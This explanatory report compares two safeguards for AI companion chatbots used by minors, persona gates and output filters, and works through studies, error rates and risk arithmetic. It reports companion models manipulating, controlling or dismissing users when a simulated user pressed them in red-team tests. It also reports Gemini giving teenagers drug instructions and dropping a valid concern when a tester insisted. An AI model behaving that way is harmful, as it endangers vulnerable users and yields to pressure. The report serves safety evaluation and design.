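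A filter can read the new reply alone, the reply with the user's last message, or the whole conversation. If a character writes "You should do it tonight," the reply alone doesn't show whether "it" is a maths assignment or a suicide attempt. The user's last message may make this clear, or the relevant message may be fifty messages back.

A filter that reads more of the chat takes more computation. Over 100 exchanges, a filter that rereads the whole chat at each turn processes 5,050 exchanges (1 + 2 + … + 100), unless the software stores some of the earlier work. A filter that reads only the last ten exchanges processes 955, but ten exchanges after a user mentions self-harm, it no longer reads that remark.

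The service also chooses a threshold, the score at which it acts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies are harmful. With a threshold of 6, a hypothetical filter catches 60 of them and blocks 50 harmless replies. With a threshold of 4, it catches 90 but blocks 900 harmless replies. The extra blocking may be justified for encouragement of suicide but not for swearing, so a service can set a different threshold for each category.

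When the filter flags a reply, the service can show a notice, have the model write another reply, or display crisis information. If the model replaces the reply without telling the user, the story continues, but she never learns that her character keeps producing harmful replies. The service could also alert a parent. Schenck (2026) reports in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* that Gemini filtered its output for minors but could not report chats to parents, although Google appeared to be building such alerts.

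### How well filters catch harm in companion chats

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionSafe*, tested how companion models fail and trained a filter on the failures. (They are a different team from the one that tested Character.AI's Best Friend.) They used language models to write 1,300 situations, each with a user, a companion suited to that user, and a scenario meant to provoke one of 135 harmful behaviours in 13 categories.

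Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user and pressed for the harmful behaviour. Ten models played the companion without being told what was being tested. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results, and its judgments closely matched those of human judges in a sample of 390 dialogues.

The average share of dialogues containing the harmful behaviour rose from 9.8% with one turn to 19.7% with three, 25.1% with five and 28.1% with seven. In the seven-turn dialogues that contained it, the behaviour first appeared in the opening reply only 16% of the time, and after the third reply 44% of the time. A filter that checked only the opening reply would therefore miss most of these dialogues.

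Averaged over the four lengths, GPT-5.6 Luna failed in 3.8% of dialogues and Qwen3-32B in 43.2%. These rates measure how models behave under pressure, not how often real users encounter harm. In a smaller comparison, switching the simulated user to GPT-4o mini lowered the failure rate from 18.7% to 5.1%.

To train their filter, the researchers created up to two examples from each failed dialogue: one that stopped just before the first harmful reply, labeled "safe", and one that included that reply, labeled "unsafe". Together, they show the filter where the conversation went wrong. The researchers used 16,846 examples to retrain Llama Guard 3, an existing filter from Meta, and called the result CompanionGuard.

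They then compared several filters on 857 other examples, 528 unsafe and 329 safe. The paper reports accuracy and F1, and together with the size of each group these determine how many examples each filter got wrong in each direction:

| Filter | Unsafe conversations caught | Safe conversations wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 | 23% | 9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 47% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, given the 13 categories | 46% | 19% |
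| Gemini 3.8 Flash, given the 13 categories | 71% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, given the 13 categories | about 82% | about 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, given the 13 categories | 94% | 73% |
| CompanionGuard | 74% | 27% |

The first three are general-purpose filters, and each missed more than half of the unsafe conversations. GPT-5.6 Luna caught nearly all of them but also flagged most of the safe ones. The F1 scores don't show this difference. A filter that flagged every conversation would score 76.2%, almost as much as CompanionGuard (77.5%) or GPT-5.6 Luna (78.6%). A service buying a filter should therefore ask for both error rates.

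The better-known version of the filter, trained on examples that stop at the first harmful reply, interrupts far fewer harmless chats but misses a little more harm than a version trained on whole failed dialogues. The whole-dialogue version wrongly flagged 46% of safe conversations and, by the same calculation, caught about 80% of unsafe ones.

Ordinary chats would probably produce fewer false alarms than this test, because every safe example came from just before a failure, when the simulated user was already pressing for it. The judge also looked only for the one behaviour under test, so some "safe" conversations may have contained another kind of harm that a filter correctly flagged.

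The filter also caught much less outside the test. On CompanionHarm, a separate set of 1,391 real companion conversations, CompanionGuard flagged 8% of the safe conversations but caught only 32% of the harmful ones. Training on companion failures still helped, since Llama Guard 3, which was given the same categories but not that training, caught 17%.

Some harms are especially hard to recognise. On the researchers' own test, CompanionGuard's F1 was 78% for control, 46% for manipulation and 24% for disregard (dismissing the user's feelings). The original Llama Guard 3 scored zero on all three, even when its instructions included the categories.

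Another category was infidelity, in which a companion expresses love for someone else. GPT-5.6 Luna did this in 27% of the relevant tests, despite its low overall failure rate. A parent may object more to the child having a romantic AI companion at all than to the companion being unfaithful. Blocking children's access to romantic characters addresses both concerns without needing a filter to detect infidelity.

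### What filters flag in ordinary role-play

Deng and colleagues' two-week study shows what a widely used filter flags when adults chat freely, though the study was not a test of filters. They rebuilt 500 popular Character.AI characters on GPT-4.1 and ran all 17,305 pairs of messages through OpenAI's moderation tool. Two of the researchers then checked the flagged pairs.

| Participants | Pairs flagged for any reason | Pairs flagged for self-harm |
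| --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy (57 people) | 24.2% | 0.4% |
| Mainly anxious (12) | 6.0% | 0.1% |
| Mildly distressed (10) | 11.2% | 0.4% |
| Depressed, lonely and anxious (23) | 8.8% | 0.6% |

The healthiest participants had by far the most flags. Violence and harassment made up 97% of all flags, and much of the flagged content may have been harmless fiction. In one example, a participant gleefully described cutting off an enemy's head while Sukuna, an anime villain, cheered. In another, a participant and the superhero Miles Morales made fun of "fat cats". A filter that blocked every flagged exchange would interrupt the healthiest participants in about one of every four exchanges.

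The number of flags is therefore a poor guide to who needs help, but the type of flag may be more useful. Self-harm accounted for 7% of flags in the most distressed group and under 2% in the healthy group. One person in the distressed group asked Walter White, the drug maker from *Breaking Bad*, whether he would rather die or go to prison, and the character chose death. That answer is reasonable for the character but worrying if the person is really asking about their own life, and the researchers note that the system could not reliably distinguish the two cases.

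Flags rarely came at the start of a day's chat. On average, the first appeared between 13% and 46% of the way through. The characters seldom refused violence but did refuse sexual requests. Participants' mood sometimes dropped after an explicit refusal. One healthy participant's mood score fell from 5 to 3 after a character declined with a joke. A filter's notice might be just as unwelcome, so its wording needs testing too.

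General-purpose models also differ widely in how they treat fiction. *AICompanionBench* compared 20 models on 2,123 real Replika conversations, of which 465 were harmless. Mistral Medium 3 wrongly flagged 90% of the harmless ones. A small Qwen model flagged just 3% of them, but it chose the right category only about half the time. Some models classed an imaginary kidnapping as physical aggression, although the user and Replika were telling the story together.

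All 20 models had trouble with manipulation, and they were right less than 80% of the time when they applied that label. A threat of violence contains recognisable words, but "I suppose you'd rather be with your friends" may be manipulation or a joke.

### Why dependence gets past a filter

It isn't alarming for a boy to say goodnight to a character. If he can no longer sleep without doing so, something is wrong, but his message looks the same. Namvarpour and colleagues defined dependence both by how often someone used the chatbot and by what had become less important to them than using it. The boy may never mention in the chat what he has given up.

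In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. They excluded conversations that were purely role-play. Several people read each conversation and checked it for 14 behaviours, such as relying on the AI for comfort or letting it decide whether a feeling was justified.

At least one of these behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Most of these messages were innocent when read alone. The two most common behaviours were sharing details of one's private life and treating the AI as a real companion, for instance by asking about its life as a spy. The researchers found evidence of harm in only 12 of the conversations, so a service that blocked every message containing one of these behaviours would mostly block friendly messages.

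These signs were also in the *users'* messages. A filter that reads only the character's replies would not see them.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether open models could detect the behaviours when given up to five messages before and after the one being judged. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one set-up worked reasonably well. No set-up detected the other two, which were claiming to no longer need other people and compulsively returning to the AI, but the data contained only five examples of the first and one of the second. A live filter can't use messages that haven't been sent yet, although an end-of-day review can include the later messages.

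The test also made the task easier by including one positive example for every four negatives. In the full set, only 16 of 12,726 user messages claimed that the AI had an exclusive place in the person's life. A detector that caught 95% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce about 15 correct flags and 127 false ones.

A service can do better by adding up weak signs over time. Suppose a filter gives each message a dependence score, x, and keeps a running total, S, that shrinks by a tenth at every step:

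Sₜ = 0.9 × Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ

If every message scores 0.2, a filter that acts only when a single message scores 0.8 or more never triggers, but the running total passes 1.5 at the fourteenth message. If only one message in ten scores 0.2 and the others score zero, the total never gets much above 0.3. The service can therefore respond to a boy who sends such messages all evening without bothering one who occasionally says he missed his character.

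The response should be mild at first because the evidence is weak. Nguyen and colleagues argue for safeguards that strengthen as patterns repeat and combine. A service might first suggest a break, then shorten sessions, and restrict the character only if the pattern continues.

Even a good running total measures the conversation and not its effect on the person's life, which is also hard to measure. The rise in depression that Deng and colleagues found after some users stopped chatting is weaker evidence than it looks. It occurred in the mildly distressed group, which had only ten people. The paper gives a p-value of 0.040, but the test statistic of 1.05 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29, so the rise could easily be due to chance. The group was also less depressed after two weeks than at the start.

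### Gemini for teenagers

Google's Gemini shows that a limit on personas can work even when the content is still a problem. Common Sense Media's *Gemini with Teen Protections* describes the version for 13- to 17-year-olds as essentially the adult product with extra filters. It consistently refused when testers tried to make it act as a companion or take part in sexual or other role-play, which fits the persona protections Google has described.

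The same product gave test accounts specific instructions for obtaining illegal drugs. It also gave information about dangerous household chemicals and medicines after users had mentioned hurting themselves in the same chat. In one long conversation, Gemini suggested that a user might be having a delusion, then backed down when the tester insisted that nothing was wrong. It handled short, obvious questions about mental health much better.

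Common Sense Media's *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) announced a "High Risk" rating on September 5. The assessment gives examples but no failure rates, so it can't show how much better the persona limit worked than the filters. Gemini refused to be called a friend, but it still gave teenagers plenty of emotional support, which Common Sense Media counts as companionship.

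After more recent tests, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute called the AI features in Google Search an "unacceptable risk" for children, according to *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe* (McNeal, 2026). Google replied that the testers had used a narrow set of contrived queries.

The closest comparison is with OpenAI's teenage mode for ChatGPT. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the mode launched. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play, but other protections failed and some got worse, and the institute rated it an "Unacceptable Risk". According to KQED's *ChatGPT for Teens Has Special Safeguards*, it still talked to teenagers like a friend. In both products, the model refused an obviously forbidden role much more reliably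 than it avoided dangerous content or talking like a companion.

### Gate and filter compared

| | Persona gate | Output filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harms caught | Unsuitable relationships, even when every line is innocent | Explicit or dangerous text from any character |
| Harms missed | Bad advice from permitted characters | Slow dependence, subtle manipulation, harm that depends on earlier messages |
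| Errors | A wrong rating affects every chat with that character | A wrong decision usually affects one reply |
| Delay | Almost none once the character has a rating | Some at every reply |
| Privacy | The service needs the user's age or signs of vulnerability | The service has to process private conversations |
| Ease of audit | Easy to check which characters open, harder to check their ratings | Needs many conversations and agreement on what counts as harm |
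| Cost to permitted users | Adults may have to prove their age, and teenagers lose some characters | Interrupted stories and blocked harmless replies |

The delay depends on how the service displays text. If replies appear word by word, the service has to either hold them back until the filter finishes or remove words the user has already read.

The gate does slightly better in the privacy row, but only if the age check is modest. A filter that is stricter for minors also requires users' ages, so a service with both safeguards collects both ages and conversations. The service can at least avoid sending the conversations to another company, which is why Nguyen and colleagues ran all their detectors on their own machines.

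### How much the two stop together

Suppose the gate stops 80% of harmful exchanges and the filter, tested separately, also stops 80%. What remains is the share that both miss:

P(both miss) = P(gate misses) × P(filter misses, given that the gate missed)

If the gate and the filter each miss 20% of the harm and their failures are independent, 4% gets past both (0.2 × 0.2). If the filter instead misses half of what the gate misses, 10% gets past both (0.2 × 0.5). That is two and a half times as much harm, even though each safeguard still misses 20% on its own.

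In the second case, the filter still misses 20 out of 100 harmful exchanges. Ten of these are among the 20 that the gate missed, and the gate stopped the other ten. Adding the filter would achieve nothing if the gate had missed all 20 of the exchanges that the filter misses, and the two together would stop all 100 exchanges if the gate had missed none of them.

A service therefore shouldn't multiply scores from separate tests of the gate and the filter. It should test the filter on conversations with characters that minors can open, since the filter will only have to handle those. It must also adjust the gate's 80% figure to account for users who encounter the same harm with another character.

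The failures probably overlap. The devoted best friend passes both the gate and the filter because his definition and his replies look innocent. If a service uses the same language model to rate definitions and check replies, a form of manipulation that the model fails to detect can pass both checks.

A mistake about age can disable both safeguards at once. Suppose the service treats 10% of minors' accounts as adult, so neither the gate nor the stricter filter applies to them. Even if the safeguards are independent for the other minors, the remaining harm is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.04, or 13.6%. In that case, better age checks would help more than a better filter.

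The two safeguards overlap less on other failures. Gemini's limits on role-play didn't stop it from giving drug instructions, but a better filter could catch those. A gate can remove an adult boyfriend character whose lines would never trigger a filter. Combining the safeguards helps most when the service designs each one to catch what the other misses.

The two safeguards together also produce more false alarms than either alone. If the gate blocks 10% of harmless chats and the filter wrongly interrupts 5% of the rest, 14.5% of harmless chats are blocked or interrupted (1 − 0.90 × 0.95).

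### Joining the gate to the filter

The gate's rating of a character can help the filter interpret an ambiguous reply. Take "Let's keep this between us", and suppose it is ten times as common in harmful exchanges as in harmless ones. The chance that a particular reply is harmful also depends on who is speaking:

odds after reading the reply = odds before × 10

If one in 1,000 of a maths tutor's replies is harmful, a reply containing the line has about a 1% chance of being harmful. If one in 20 of a jealous boyfriend's replies is harmful, the same line raises the chance to about 34%. A service that blocks replies with at least a 20% chance of harm would block the line from the boyfriend but allow it from the tutor.

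This saves harmless characters from many interruptions, but it means one mistake can weaken both safeguards. If the gate wrongly rates the devoted friend as low-risk, the filter relaxes for that character too. The service can prevent this by letting a rating make the filter stricter than a standard threshold, but never more lenient. On the 1-to-7 scale, the standard threshold might be 5, with a stricter threshold of 4 for a villain. A tutor would stay at 5, however safe he seemed.

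Some rules should be the same for every character. They might cover encouragement of suicide, information about suicide methods, and sexual content involving minors. No character definition, user setting or long-running story should be able to weaken these rules. If a definition could, a creator might write that a character's threats are always jokes, and the filter might then allow them.

The service therefore has to give the filter the character's text as evidence, not instructions. Liao, Li and colleagues took a similar precaution by marking each dialogue as material for their judge to classify.

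A floor can still allow some dark lines, such as Walter White saying in a story that he would rather die than go to prison. But if the user has recently sounded hopeless, the service could pause the role-play and ask plainly, in its own voice, whether they are thinking about suicide. To test the floor, an auditor can send the same crisis messages to a tutor, a villain, a boyfriend and the plain assistant. Their tone may differ, but all four should direct the user to help.

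The gate can also use information from the filter. Suppose the filter normally flags 1% of tutors' replies, and one tutor has 30 flags in 1,000 replies instead of the expected ten. Chance alone would very rarely produce so many, so the service should close the character to minors until someone has reviewed it. It should compare characters of the same type, because a pirate will be flagged for sword fights that wouldn't come up with a tutor.

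The devoted friend may never get enough flags for the service to notice him, so the service needs the running total of dependence signs. If several of the minors who talk to him show the same pattern, the service has a reason to change his rating, even though the filter has never blocked any of his messages.
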